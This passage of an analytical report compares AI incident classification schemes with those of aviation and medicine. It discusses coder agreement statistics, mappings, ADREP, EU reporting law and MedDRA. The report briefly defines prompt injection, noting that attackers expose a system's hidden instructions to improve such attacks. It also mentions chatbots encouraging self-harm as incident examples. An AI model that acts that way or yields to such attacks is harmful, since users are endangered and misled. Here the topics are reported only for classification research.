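| AIAAIC harm fields | Who suffered? | External: an individual. Internal: Facebook's reputation |
| MIT domain | Which area of risk does it belong to? | False information, lack of capability, unequal performance across groups, or over-reliance on AI |

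Most of these labels don't conflict, because they describe different aspects of an event. A database that stored both kinds of label, such as "translation" and "violation of rights", would let a researcher find how often translation systems have led to violations of rights.

The two MIT rows are more troublesome. The causal taxonomy allows only one answer about who caused the problem. "AI" is reasonable because the software made the mistake, but so is "other", which includes interactions between people and AI, because police officers chose to make an arrest based on a machine translation. Two coders could therefore contradict each other. The domain taxonomy has the same problem, with four defensible answers instead of two. If each coder had to name a single domain, one might file the incident under misinformation and another under technical failures.

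Coders could also disagree when applying CSET's test, which requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. In this case the link depends on a decision by police officers. A strict coder might conclude that their decision broke the link and that this was not an AI harm.

A different taxonomy wouldn't settle such disagreements, because they arise between people using the same one. Researchers can measure how common these disagreements are.

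### How Cohen's kappa works

The percentage of incidents on which two coders agree overstates their consistency, because they would agree on some incidents even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two coders read the same 100 incidents and decide whether the user in each one relied too heavily on the AI system. Both say yes to 20 incidents and no to 60. They disagree about the other 20, with each coder saying yes to 10 of them. They agree on 80% of the incidents.

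Each coder has said yes 30 times in 100. If they had answered at random at that rate, both would have said yes to 9% of the incidents (0.3 × 0.3) and no to 49% (0.7 × 0.7). They would have agreed on 58% by luck. Kappa compares how far they beat luck with how far they could have beaten it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

They managed about half of the improvement on chance that was available to them.

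Now suppose over-reliance is rare, and each coder says yes to only ten incidents, but never to the same one. They still agree on 80%, since both say no to the other 80. But chance agreement is now 82%, so kappa is about −0.11. The percentage is as high as before even though the coders never agreed on a case of over-reliance. With 24 subdomains to choose from, many categories in an incident database will be rare, so coders can have a high percentage of agreement while seldom agreeing on which incidents belong in a category.

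Kappa depends on how common each category is in the sample, so a kappa of 0.6 from one set of incidents isn't strictly comparable with 0.6 from another.

### How well do coders agree?

According to the AI Incident Database, CSET had two annotators classify each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed their work, and random quality checks followed before publication. CSET also repeatedly revised its definitions and examples. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the variation between annotators but didn't remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

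In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) measured how consistently coders applied a taxonomy of AI security incidents, which are attacks on AI systems. Two of the team first tried the taxonomy on 16 incidents and revised it. Three of the team then used the new version to tag five incidents. Because coders could attach any number of tags, the team measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags that coders share by the number of different tags they used in total. If two coders use three tags each and have two in common, they have used four different tags between them and score 0.5.

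Agreement scores for the five incidents ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and averaged 0.71, which Bieringer and colleagues call good agreement. This is encouraging, but the index does not correct for chance, five incidents is a very small sample, and the coders had helped to design the taxonomy. People with only the written definitions would probably agree less. The coders disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. The European standards body ETSI has since based a reporting standard on the taxonomy, so more people will soon be using it than have tested it.

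The team also tested an unspecified version of ChatGPT, and its agreement with the human coders was about 0.55. They concluded that language models should only support human coders. That was fair for the model they tested, but their result is weak evidence about the much stronger models available in late 2026.

A language model did better in a newer comparison. Mengesha and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to pick out matching entries for their study of chatbots and self-harm. They tested it on that question and on another about injuries involving driverless cars. Three people judged a sample of incidents for the driverless-car question, and four did so for the chatbot question. They decided separately whether each incident involved the right subject and the right kind of harmful event, and counted it as a full match if it met both criteria. The table gives the average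 kappa between pairs of people and between the model and each person.

| Judgement | Driverless cars: people with people | Driverless cars: model with people | Chatbots: people with people | Chatbots: model with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Right harmful event | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Full match | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On full matches, the model agreed with people better than people agreed with each other, but the rows above don't show that it outperformed them. For driverless cars, the model was much worse than people at recognising the harmful event. For chatbots, one pairing of the model with a person produced a perfect kappa of 1, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect that the person may have seen the model's answers. They ran the model only once per question and describe the exercise as a sanity check.

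The coders also had an easier task than most, because they only had to decide whether an incident matched a single, precisely worded question. A coder using a full taxonomy has to choose among dozens of categories with unclear boundaries. Human agreement was only 0.56 on the simpler task, which suggests it could be lower with a full taxonomy.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative similarly says that the model behind its tracker agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. That may not be a high standard, since the two reviewers who rated severity for MIT had a weighted kappa of 0.31.

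The largest test concerns a list from OWASP, which publishes widely used rankings of software security risks. For *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) collected 6,639 incidents and had three language models assign each one to one of 20 risk categories or to none of them. Most of the incidents came from databases of software flaws, and 342 came from AIAAIC.

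They estimated the precision of each category, which is the share of incidents given a label that fit it. Precision was 93% for two categories, one of them "prompt injection", in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. It was 31% for the exposure of a system's hidden instructions. Attackers often expose those instructions to write a better prompt injection, so one incident can easily involve both. Precision was only 13% for weaknesses in "vectors and embeddings", the numerical form in which AI systems store text for searching.

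One of the project's authors also reviewed 1,200 incidents by hand, first without seeing the models' votes and then with them. The reviewer's first answer differed from the models' consensus about 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer still overruled the consensus on 553 incidents, or 46%. The votes may have drawn attention to details the reviewer had missed, or they may simply have swayed the reviewer. A second person working separately could have helped to distinguish between these explanations, and Lambros and Wilson call the lack of one the central limitation of their analysis.

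They attribute the high rates to ambiguous categories, and some certainly are ambiguous. A faked video that spreads political lies is misinformation, a use of AI as a weapon and possibly a way around a safety filter, and the list has a separate entry for each. In a smaller check, the team applied the same taxonomy to 46 incidents that another OWASP group had collected, and only 26% of the label assignments matched. That result is more worrying for anyone who wants to combine records.

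Their headline kappa of 0.20 compares the experts' ranking of the risks with a ranking based on the incidents, so it does not measure how well coders agree.

Older fields, such as aviation, have the same problem. *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system* (Olsen and Shorrock, 2010) tested a taxonomy of human error that the Australian Defence Force used for air traffic control incidents. In one study, many people coded the same two reports. In another, one person recoded a large set that others had already analysed, and in the third, four people repeated their own coding months later. Agreement was low in all three studies, for broad categories as well as detailed ones. The third result is especially troubling because people who can't reproduce their own labels are unlikely to match someone else's.

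Agreement was higher in a patient-safety study. Forrey, Pedersen and Schneider (2007), in *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors*, asked hospital staff to rate the severity of written scenarios on a nine-level scale. Kappa was 0.61, and it rose to 0.74 when the researchers merged the levels into six. Using fewer categories usually makes agreement easier but loses detail.

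Much of the gap probably comes from the difference between the two tasks. Coders can read in a written scenario how badly the patient was hurt, but they have to infer why a controller made a mistake. People who code AI incidents often have to infer at least as much, because they work from news stories whose authors never saw inside the system. This may be why the MIT reviewers agreed so little even about severity.

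### What unreliable labels do to a mapping

Organisations that want to keep their own taxonomies can publish a mapping, which states how each category in one corresponds to categories in another. A mapping relates only the categories' definitions, so the accuracy of the label on each record still depends on the judgement of the person who assigned it.

Suppose two databases define "over-reliance" in the same words, so that the mapping between them is perfect, and coders at each database recognise a genuine case 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, coders at both will correctly label a genuine case that appears in both databases only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Someone who used the label to find matching records would miss 36% of them.

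False labels do at least as much damage. If another database had a category identical to OWASP's "vector and embedding weaknesses", a perfect mapping would let it import every incident with that label. By Lambros and Wilson's estimate, only about 13% of those incidents would belong in the category. Importing them would make the errors harder to notice, because the mislabelled records would be mixed with correctly labelled ones.

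Unreliable coding also makes it difficult to tell whether a mapping is any good. One way to test a mapping is to check whether the labels correspond for incidents that appear in both databases. Suppose they correspond with a kappa of 0.5. If coders within each database agree almost perfectly, the mapping is probably poor. But if coders using the same taxonomy also agree at only 0.5, the mapping may be fine. Agreement between the schemes can't be interpreted without figures for agreement within each one. Such figures are missing for the MIT taxonomies, and Slattery and colleagues say they haven't formally tested whether independent users can apply the taxonomies reliably.

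Classification mistakes do not always cancel out in a large collection. If one team habitually files political fakes under "misinformation" and another files them under "weaponised AI", their totals for those categories will differ however many records they collect. The organisations would then appear to be seeing different kinds of incidents.

### Should everyone have to agree?

AIID's founders expected disagreement over how to classify incidents, which was a reason for letting outside groups attach their own taxonomies. When the database published its first complete taxonomy, McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that "reasonable parties will have well-founded reasons" for classifying an incident differently.

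Adding a second taxonomy is a good way to handle the differences between cause and harm, but it works less well when two people apply the same taxonomy to the same facts and reach opposite conclusions. For example, it doesn't help a researcher count the incidents an AI system caused without human involvement if coders can't agree on which incidents those are.

Some of those disagreements are also reasonable, and a forced consensus would hide them. GMF's approach seems better because it requires coders to quote the passage behind each label, explain their choice and mark the label as known or only potential. A later reader can then see whether a disagreement comes from the evidence, the definition or a coding mistake. An organisation importing the record can also accept only the "known" labels.

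Georgetown students used the first version of CSET's taxonomy to label every incident that was in AIID in July 2021, but the database has since grown too large for the available annotators to label. The MIT labels now in AIID were generated automatically, according to the AI Incident Database. A language model could also write out its evidence and reasons for every label at little cost. Somebody would still need to check a sample of the labels against those of several independent human coders, and publish how often those coders agreed with one another.

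## How does aviation share its occurrence categories?

Aviation coders also disagree about labels, as the Australian air traffic study showed. But aviation authorities, unlike AI databases, share a vocabulary in which countries can send each other accident records. An international treaty and a European law support this vocabulary. The European law requires pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers to report what goes wrong.

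### The definitions and duties in Annex 13

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a treaty whose Annex 13 covers accident investigation. *Occurrence Class Taxonomy* quotes the annex's definition of an accident, which covers the period from when the first person boards an aircraft intending to fly until everyone has got off. An event in that period is an accident if the aircraft kills or seriously injures someone, suffers major damage or disappears.

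A serious incident is an event in which an accident nearly happened. The difference between a serious incident and an accident "lies only in the result", according to *ICAO severity classifications for occurrences*, a page from LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation. By that logic, the pharmacy customer who doubted the chatbot and the one who ended up in hospital would belong on the same scale, whereas the OECD's definitions put them in separate categories.

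Even a treaty definition leaves some cases unclear. The *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) notes that the definition excludes unlawful acts such as hijackings and shootdowns. Yet its list of 14 fatal accidents to large passenger and cargo aeroplanes in 2024 includes a jet that crashed in Kazakhstan after suspected outside interference, killing 38 people, which a stricter reading of the definition could exclude.

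Annex 13 also requires countries to investigate accidents and send their reports to ICAO. The sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the EU, each country has a safety investigation authority for this work. *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (Poralla, 2026) explains that this authority must notify ICAO, EASA and the other countries concerned of any accident or serious incident it learns about. It must also keep certain sensitive records from the public.

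### ADREP and the common occurrence categories

ICAO collects these reports in its Accident/Incident Data Reporting system, ADREP. The "ADREP taxonomy" is both a schema and a set of taxonomies, because it lists the fields in a record and the values each field can take. The fields include the phase of flight, the level of injury, the damage to the aircraft and the events that made up the occurrence. "Descriptive factors" add detail about what happened in each event, and "explanatory factors" give the reasons.

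ICAO's *ECCAIRS Aviation Data Definition Standard* gives fields and values numbers as well as names. The occurrence category is field 430, and the category for airport problems is value 24. Two countries can therefore display the category in different languages and still exchange the same code.

The categories come from a separate group, the CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team. ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a US body of officials and industry leaders, set it up in 1999. According to *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*, the two organisations wanted to remove obstacles to analysing and sharing safety data, and existing taxonomies often did not cover hazards from new technology. Airlines, manufacturers, pilots' associations and regulators supply experts to the team.

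The team's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2013) has 36 categories, such as "loss of control – inflight", "runway excursion" and "bird". Each has a short code, a definition and usage notes that address specific borderline cases. For example, a genuine alarm from an aircraft's collision-avoidance system belongs under mid-air collisions and near collisions, but a false alarm from faulty equipment belongs under system failure. If a navigation error led to a near collision, the coder should use both the collision category and the navigation one.

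AI taxonomies would benefit from notes like these. Coders could check a note to see whether to use one label or two when entries overlap, as prompt injection and the exposure of hidden instructions do on OWASP's list.

The team doesn't expect organisations to replace their existing systems immediately, but offers the categories as a target for those building new systems. Some authorities still prefer their own categories. *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*, from Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, broadly follows ADREP's structure but includes only categories that are frequently reported or important. The ATSB argues that a relatively simple scheme greatly improves data quality.

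Even with common categories, aviation authorities need mappings. An ICAO paper for the Asia-Pacific region describes a mapping between a regional airspace-monitoring group's categories and the common ones. Analysts needed it to work out what they could learn from the group's data about the risk of mid-air collisions.

ICAO also has a group that checks how countries have classified accidents involving aeroplanes over 5,700 kg. According to an ICAO working paper, its members include about 17 countries, eight international organisations and eight major manufacturers, such as Boeing and Airbus. AI databases would do well to copy this practice, but checking classifications is easier in aviation because it has so few serious accidents.

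### Coding the crash at Muan

On 29 December 2024, a Boeing 737-800 landed at Muan International Airport in South Korea with its landing gear up. According to EASA, it overran the runway at high speed, hit an earth bank around a concrete structure supporting landing-guidance antennas, and burst into flames. The crash killed 179 people.

A coder could turn that account into a record as follows. This is an illustration, not the official coding.

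1. The coder classes the occurrence as an accident, because people died, and fills in fields such as the aircraft type, the injuries and the damage.
2. The coder lists the events in order: a landing with the gear up, an overrun, a collision and a fire. Each gets a phase of flight.
3. The coder picks every occurrence category that applies, using the definitions and usage notes.
4. The coder keeps a written account of the accident with the codes.

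Four categories fit the facts in EASA's account:

| What happened | Category | Why it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft landed with its gear up | Abnormal runway contact | The usage notes name gear-up landings |
| It ran off the end of the runway | Runway excursion | It left the runway while landing |
| It hit a structure at the airport | Aerodrome | The notes include obstacles on airport property |
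| It caught fire after the collision | Fire/smoke (post-impact) | The fire followed the impact |

More categories may apply once investigators know why the gear was up. If a fault was responsible, the coder should add a system-failure category, according to the notes. If the aircraft struck a bird earlier in the flight, the coder would also add "bird". A coder with only EASA's account would have to leave these out and update the record later.

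If coders could choose only one category, they would probably pick runway excursion, and a researcher looking for accidents involving obstacles at airports would miss Muan. The disadvantage of using several is that one accident counts in four totals, so adding up the category totals overstates the number of accidents.

Categories also don't show the order of events. In August 2024 an ATR 72 airliner flew into icing conditions near São Paulo, lost control and crashed, killing 62 people. Its categories would include "icing" and "loss of control – inflight". An aircraft that lost control first and then fell through icy cloud could get the same two categories, so the record must also include the sequence of events to distinguish the two accidents.

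Readers need the written account of an occurrence to learn anything more specific than its category. The "Aerodrome" category, for example, covers faulty runway lights and poor snow clearance as well as concrete structures. The US National Transportation Safety Board's database, which McGregor studied when designing the AI Incident Database (AIID), lets people search the full text of its reports as well as fields such as weather and phase of flight.

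### ECCAIRS and the EU's reporting law

European authorities exchange their records through ECCAIRS (European Co-ordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems), software that uses the ADREP taxonomy. Countries use it to send their records to a common database, the European Central Repository. The current version, ECCAIRS 2, came out in October 2020.

Countries outside the EU can also use ECCAIRS. EASA's *European Coordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems (ECCAIRS) 2* describes three options. A country can report through a basic website that ICAO hosts, usually for free, or pay for its own national database. It can also keep its existing system and connect it to ECCAIRS with software that translates the data. *ECCAIRS 2*, on ICAO's news site Uniting Aviation, says that countries' separate systems had made international comparison harder.

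Common software didn't guarantee that countries would share useful data. A 2003 EU directive had required them to collect and exchange reports, but countries interpreted it differently. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) reports that some also held back records because they feared others would use them to compare countries' safety performance. The records that did arrive had lost so much identifying detail that safety authorities couldn't see crucial facts. The software could have transmitted these facts, so this obstacle was institutional.

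The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) replaced the directive. It covers any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected. A separate list specifies which occurrences people must report, and they can report others voluntarily. Pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and airport staff all have reporting duties, normally with a 72-hour limit. Their employers then have 30 days to send the authorities a preliminary analysis, and normally three months to send a final one.

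The Regulation also lets organisations keep their own databases, as long as the formats are compatible with ECCAIRS and ADREP. Guidance from the British regulator, the CAA, has a section on how to comply. To address the fear of sharing, the Regulation limits how authorities use the data and protects people who report. Safety authorities across the EU get full access to the repository but may use it only to improve safety. Under a principle called "just culture", employers and authorities shouldn't punish honest mistakes, but they can still act on gross negligence and deliberate violations.

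### Scoring how bad an occurrence could have been

An accident isn't always more dangerous than an incident. If a baggage truck badly damages a parked airliner, that is an accident. If two full airliners miss each other by a few metres, that is only a serious incident. The EASA review uses a similar pair of examples to explain the European Risk Classification Scheme, which national authorities have had to apply since January 2023. An assessor works through three questions:

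1. What type of accident would most likely have followed if the event had got worse? The answer, such as "airborne collision", is the event's key risk area.
2. How many people could that accident have killed, given the size of the aircraft? Together with the first answer, this sets a letter for severity, with X the most severe.
3. How close did the event come to that accident? The assessor considers which barriers, such as a cockpit alarm, still stood in the way. This sets a digit from 0 to 9, and a lower digit generally means a closer call.

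An event scored X3 could have killed many people and came fairly close to doing so. An event scored X9 could have been just as deadly but had more protection left.

AI databases could also score how bad the outcome could have been separately from how close it came to happening. A single severity rating for the pharmacy chatbot's advice would be low for the customer who ignored it and higher for the one who went to hospital. With separate scores, the two cases would have the same potential severity but differ in closeness. The main difficulty would be agreeing on the barriers to harm, because the only one in the pharmacy case was one customer's scepticism, whereas aviation has standard procedures and alarms.

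### What the pooled records reveal

The scores let EASA rank dangers by more than frequency. National authorities scored 9,533 occurrences involving air traffic services in 2023 and 2024. Airborne collision ranked highest for total risk, with 3,786 occurrences, which is unsurprising because a controller's main job is to keep aircraft apart. Collision on the runway ranked second, with 903. Collision with terrain ranked third, above ground damage and other injuries, even though it had fewer occurrences (289).

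Pooled records also help EASA identify what it calls safety issues, weaknesses that affect the European aviation system as a whole. Poralla's examples include an increase in wildlife at airports during the COVID-19 pandemic and poor handling of recurring defects. To qualify, an issue has to affect, for example, more than one type of aircraft, organisation or country, which one airline's records could rarely show.

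These examples don't prove that the repository uncovered the problems. EASA also learns about such problems from experts, inspections, foreign authorities and confidential reports, and Poralla doesn't say which source revealed which issue. Under EASA's criteria, a safety issue should normally go beyond an ADREP category or event type. For example, analysts can use "bird" to gather the right records, but they still have to work out why there were more birds.

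### What still goes wrong

Many of the repository's records are incomplete. EASA found that 41% of the roughly 690,000 records added in 2023 and 2024 had no risk score, although the score is mandatory. Another 13% had a score marked "pending", and one country accounted for about 96% of those. Only 28% had both a score and a key risk area. EASA's rankings therefore give more weight to countries that fill in the fields, and the main dangers in other countries could be different.

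Some of the completed scores also look wrong. About a fifth of the scored accidents and serious incidents were in the low-risk group, which EASA says it wouldn't expect. Some of these scores may be correct, because an accident can involve little danger to life, as the baggage-truck accident shows. It is harder to explain the 1,360 occurrences that authorities labelled as having no effect on safety but scored X4, which indicates an elevated risk. The label or the score must be wrong, or the people who assigned them understood the terms differently.

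Countries also differ in how they share reports with each other. The European Commission found that some countries upload reports that concern another country without telling it, so the other country may never act on them. At a workshop for the evaluation, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to their reports after submission.

The Commission estimated that the work also costs national authorities €7.7 million a year, with an average of three extra full-time staff per country. Some authorities said that collecting and processing reports left them little time to analyse them. An AI scheme with dozens of mandatory fields could easily have the same problems.

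### How much credit does the taxonomy deserve?

The timing suggests that the common categories can explain only part of the improvement in aviation safety. According to EASA, accidents have fallen markedly since 1970, though more slowly in recent years, but the Common Taxonomy Team began work only in 1999. ADREP provided some standard coding before then, but aircraft, training and air traffic control were also improving.

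The EU's Regulation offers a more recent test, although it changed several things at once. The European Commission reports that the accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the Regulation came into force. But the rate had been falling since 2014, before the Regulation applied, and many organisations already had to run safety management systems under other rules. The evaluation draws "no firm conclusions" about whether the Regulation reduced accidents, then concludes that it did so "to some extent". The second conclusion is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measured effect.

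The evidence that the law increased reporting is much stronger. The Commission's consultants forecast how many reports there would have been without the law, allowing for traffic growth, and the actual number was well above that. They also estimated that reports were about 10% more complete. According to EASA's later figures, reports rose from 15 per 1,000 airport movements in 2016 to 35 in 2024.

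It isn't clear whether people reported more because they had to or because they felt safe doing so. The Commission found that 11 countries had failed to appoint a body to enforce just culture, and only seven had any arrangement with their courts about using safety reports. This patchy protection might suggest that the legal duty mattered more, but that is hard to check because most countries' databases don't distinguish mandatory reports from voluntary ones.

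Without independent investigation, coders would have little to put in the fields that explain why an accident happened. If AIID adopted ADREP's explanatory factors, its editors would have to leave most of them blank or guess, as GMF's coders often had to. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) therefore recommends both a standard classification and an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents. The agency would probably do more than the classification to improve knowledge of causes.

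### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Aviation authorities know who is flying and how much. In 2024, according to EASA, 623 licensed operators flew just over 7,000 commercial aeroplanes in the EU on more than 7.7 million flights. These counts let EASA treat a rise in reports per airport movement as a sign of a good safety culture rather than of more dangerous airports. Almost anyone can deploy a chatbot without a licence, and often only the developer knows how many people use it, so Mengesha and colleagues could only roughly estimate harm per conversation.

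McGregor observes that aviation accidents also share "a well-defined operational context", whereas people can use AI in any context. Every flight has a take-off and a landing, so a field for the phase of flight makes sense in every record. No similar field would suit both a chatbot that gives medical advice and a program that ranks job applicants. Aviation's categories also deal mostly with physical danger, so they would be little help in classifying discrimination or a faked video of a politician.

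Aviation equipment changes slowly, so old records stay useful for longer. Airlines have flown the 737-800 since 1998, and a lesson from one crash can apply to thousands of aircraft still in service. An AI company may have replaced a model before anyone has finished investigating it. But slow change can also delay safety improvements. EASA notes that many aircraft still fly with older cockpit designs that don't reflect the lessons of past accidents, while the developer of a chatbot can sometimes fix a fault for every user overnight.

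The comparison with aviation works better for some kinds of AI than for others. Driverless taxis have few operators, and those operators need permits and know how far their cars have driven. Each trip also has recognisable stages. A scheme modelled closely on ADREP could work for them. For general-purpose chatbots, it makes more sense to borrow aviation's methods, such as usage notes and multiple categories, than its fields.

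Aviation had to adapt its occurrence categories and reporting rules to drones, a cheap technology that almost anyone could use. The Common Taxonomy Team adapted its existing categories, adding notes on problems such as a lost data link. EU lawmakers limited the duty to report. The European Commission explains that if a drone needs no certificate or declaration, the Regulation applies only when an occurrence kills or seriously injures someone or involves a crewed aircraft. This spares authorities many reports of minor crashes, but it also means that they hear little about the near misses that might warn them of a serious accident.

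## What have medicine's shared classifications achieved?

Like general-purpose AI, medicine can do harm almost anywhere, from an operating theatre to a kitchen where someone takes the wrong pill. Its shared classifications have had mixed results. Drug regulators in much of the world now describe side effects with the same list of terms, but hospitals still record their mistakes in ways that make the records hard to combine.

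Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient too much morphine. The patient's breathing slows dangerously, but a nurse notices and the patient recovers. A drug regulator will want to know what the morphine did to the patient, the pump's manufacturer will want to know what went wrong with the pump, and the hospital will want to know why nobody caught the mistake sooner. International bodies and the US government have produced a classification for each of these questions.

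| Scheme | What it consists of | Who must use it | How far it has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedDRA, for drug reactions | A list of medical terms in five levels | Drug companies that report to the main regulators | The standard for regulators in the EU, the US and Japan, and for companies that report to them |
| IMDRF terms, for medical devices | Seven separate lists of codes | Device makers in some places, including the EU for some codes | Regulators in Europe, the US and Australia |
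| WHO framework and Minimal Information Model, for patient safety | Ten broad classes, then a form with eight or ten categories | Nobody | A model for some national systems |
| Common Formats, for US patient safety | Standard forms with defined fields | Nobody | About half of the organisations that could use them for hospitals |

### MedDRA and its five levels

In the 1990s, drug companies often had to describe the same side effect in several vocabularies. European organisations mostly combined a World Health Organization (WHO) list of drug reactions with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), WHO's system for classifying illnesses. American organisations usually used a list from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Japan had its own versions. *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024), from MedDRA MSSO, the organisation that maintains MedDRA, says that converting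 data between these lists could cause delays and lose or distort information.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree common standards, took up the problem in 1994. It started from a list that the British regulator had developed. The resulting dictionary, MedDRA (the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities), was first released to the public in March 1999.

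A coder chooses the term closest to what the doctor or patient reported, and software adds the four broader levels. Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* gives the example of a patient who feels queasy:

| Level | Term |
|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Queasy |
| Preferred term | Nausea |
| High level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| High level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
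| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders |

The preferred term groups different words for the same thing, so "queasy" and "nausea" count as one reaction. MedDRA has more than 23,000 preferred terms, grouped into 27 system organ classes. A term can belong to more than one class. Influenza, for example, is both an infection and a respiratory disorder. Each preferred term has one primary class, so analysts can count it only once when they need to.

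MedDRA is a shared vocabulary, and its maintainers say they didn't design it as a formal taxonomy. Some branches are more detailed than others. It leaves out most descriptions of severity, as well as the patient's age and sex, so it has to be used within a larger schema that has fields for these.

To help organisations switch, the first release of MedDRA listed matching codes from six older vocabularies. These links covered individual terms but not the hierarchies above them, so a term could have a different preferred term in MedDRA than in its old list. The maintainers never updated the links and removed them in version 15.0, by which time most organisations had converted their data. AI incident databases could also use a mapping temporarily while they move to a shared scheme.

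New medical problems require new terms, so MedDRA users can request changes. Medical reviewers assess the requests, and a new version comes out every six months. For the March 2026 release, reviewers approved 1,042 of 1,380 requests, according to the newsletter RegIntelHub. Terms can be added sooner in an emergency. The March 2020 version had no terms for COVID-19, and a special release in April added 68, according to *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025). Regulators, academics and healthcare providers use MedDRA for free, while companies pay fees based on their turnover.

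O'Hare and colleagues, who work for the organisation that maintains MedDRA, say that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency require companies to use it when they report adverse events, and that Japan's health ministry has adopted it as a standard. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007, updated 2026) describes the use of MedDRA in electronic reports to the EU's drug safety database.

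Wide adoption doesn't show that coders choose terms consistently. ICH publishes guidance on choosing terms and updates it with every release, which suggests that the choice often isn't obvious.

### Standard queries for scattered terms

A list with thousands of precise terms can scatter similar cases. One doctor might report anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, as "anaphylactic shock", while another reports only hives, wheezing and low blood pressure. MedDRA places those three symptoms under skin, respiratory and vascular disorders. A search for "anaphylactic shock" will miss the second patient, and a search for hives will return thousands of people with a harmless rash.

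A Standardised MedDRA Query is a ready-made search for one medical question. It divides preferred terms into narrow ones, which name the condition itself, and broad ones, which might indicate it. The query for anaphylaxis sorts the broad terms into three groups: breathing problems, skin reactions and swelling, and problems with the heart or circulation. A report matches if it contains either:

- a narrow term, such as anaphylactic shock; or
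- broad terms from at least two of the three groups.

A report of hives with wheezing would match, but a report of hives alone would not. A report of an asthmatic patient with an unrelated rash would also match, so someone still has to read the reports that the query finds. Most standard queries are simpler, and in version 20.1 only ten of the 101 required such combinations. Analysts who use these combination queries have to avoid counting a patient twice if the report matches in both ways.

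Experts convened by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) helped develop the queries. According to CIOMS's *Working groups*, the library is now extensive and fewer new queries are needed.

AI databases could publish similar queries without changing their taxonomies. A query for chatbots and self-harm, for example, could include a narrow label for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide, and broader groups for the type of system, the user's state of mind and the injury. Researchers could then run the same search every year. Each team now has to devise its own search, as Mengesha and colleagues did, and another team with the same question might choose differently.

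### Separate codes for a device's problem, cause and harm

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) took a different approach, separating what went wrong with a device from why it went wrong and what happened to the patient. Its *Adverse Events Terminology* lists seven annexes, each a separate set of terms. The right-hand column below shows how a coder might fill them in for the morphine pump, in plain words instead of official codes.

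| Annex | What it covers | The morphine pump |
|---|---|---|
| A | Device problem | It delivered too much of the drug |
| B | Type of investigation | The manufacturer tested the pump |
| C | Investigation findings | A software fault |
| D | Investigation conclusion | The fault came from the design |
| E | Signs, symptoms or conditions | Slowed breathing |
| F | Health impact | A longer stay in hospital |
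| G | Device component | The dose controller |

On the day of the incident, the hospital might know only the device problem and the patient's symptoms. The manufacturer could add the cause later without changing the earlier codes. Recording the type of investigation also lets a reader judge how much evidence supports the stated cause. AI taxonomies often lack this information. GMF's labels of "known" and "potential" show how sure the coder is but not whether anyone examined the system.

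A researcher can also search for one kind of harm across different faults, or for one kind of fault whether or not it hurt anyone. If the nurse had stopped the pump before any morphine reached the patient, the device codes could have stayed the same while the health codes changed. A single list of incident types would make these searches harder.

The codes supplement the free text that a report generally contains about the problem and its immediate outcome (IMDRF, 2026). The terminology changes every year. Change requests are due by 1 September, and a new version comes out in March. *IMDRF Updates Terminologies for Categorized Adverse Event Reporting* (Boldrick and Pugh, 2025) notes that the 2025 update added 36 terms, changed 56 and retired eight.

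According to Casus Consulting, regulators in the EU, Britain, Australia and the United States use the codes, and Europe requires the device problem codes in reports of serious incidents. But some countries have implemented only part of the terminology, so a researcher could compare device problems across countries more easily than causes.

### SNOMED CT and what software can infer

Editors decide where each term belongs in MedDRA. Software does some of this work in SNOMED CT, a much larger vocabulary for patients' health records and one of the biggest formal ontologies in practical use.

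Its editors define a concept by its relations to other concepts. They can define appendicitis, for example, as a disorder that consists of inflammation and is located in the appendix. If the ontology also states that the appendix is part of the intestine, software can infer that appendicitis is an inflammatory disorder of the intestine. A hospital that searches for such disorders will then find patients whose doctors recorded only "appendicitis".

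The inferences depend on the quality of the definitions. Many SNOMED CT concepts have partial definitions, which state some features of a condition but not enough to identify it, so software can't automatically infer which other concepts belong under them. One mistake can also affect many concepts. If an editor linked the appendix to the wrong organ, every disorder of the appendix would appear in the wrong place.

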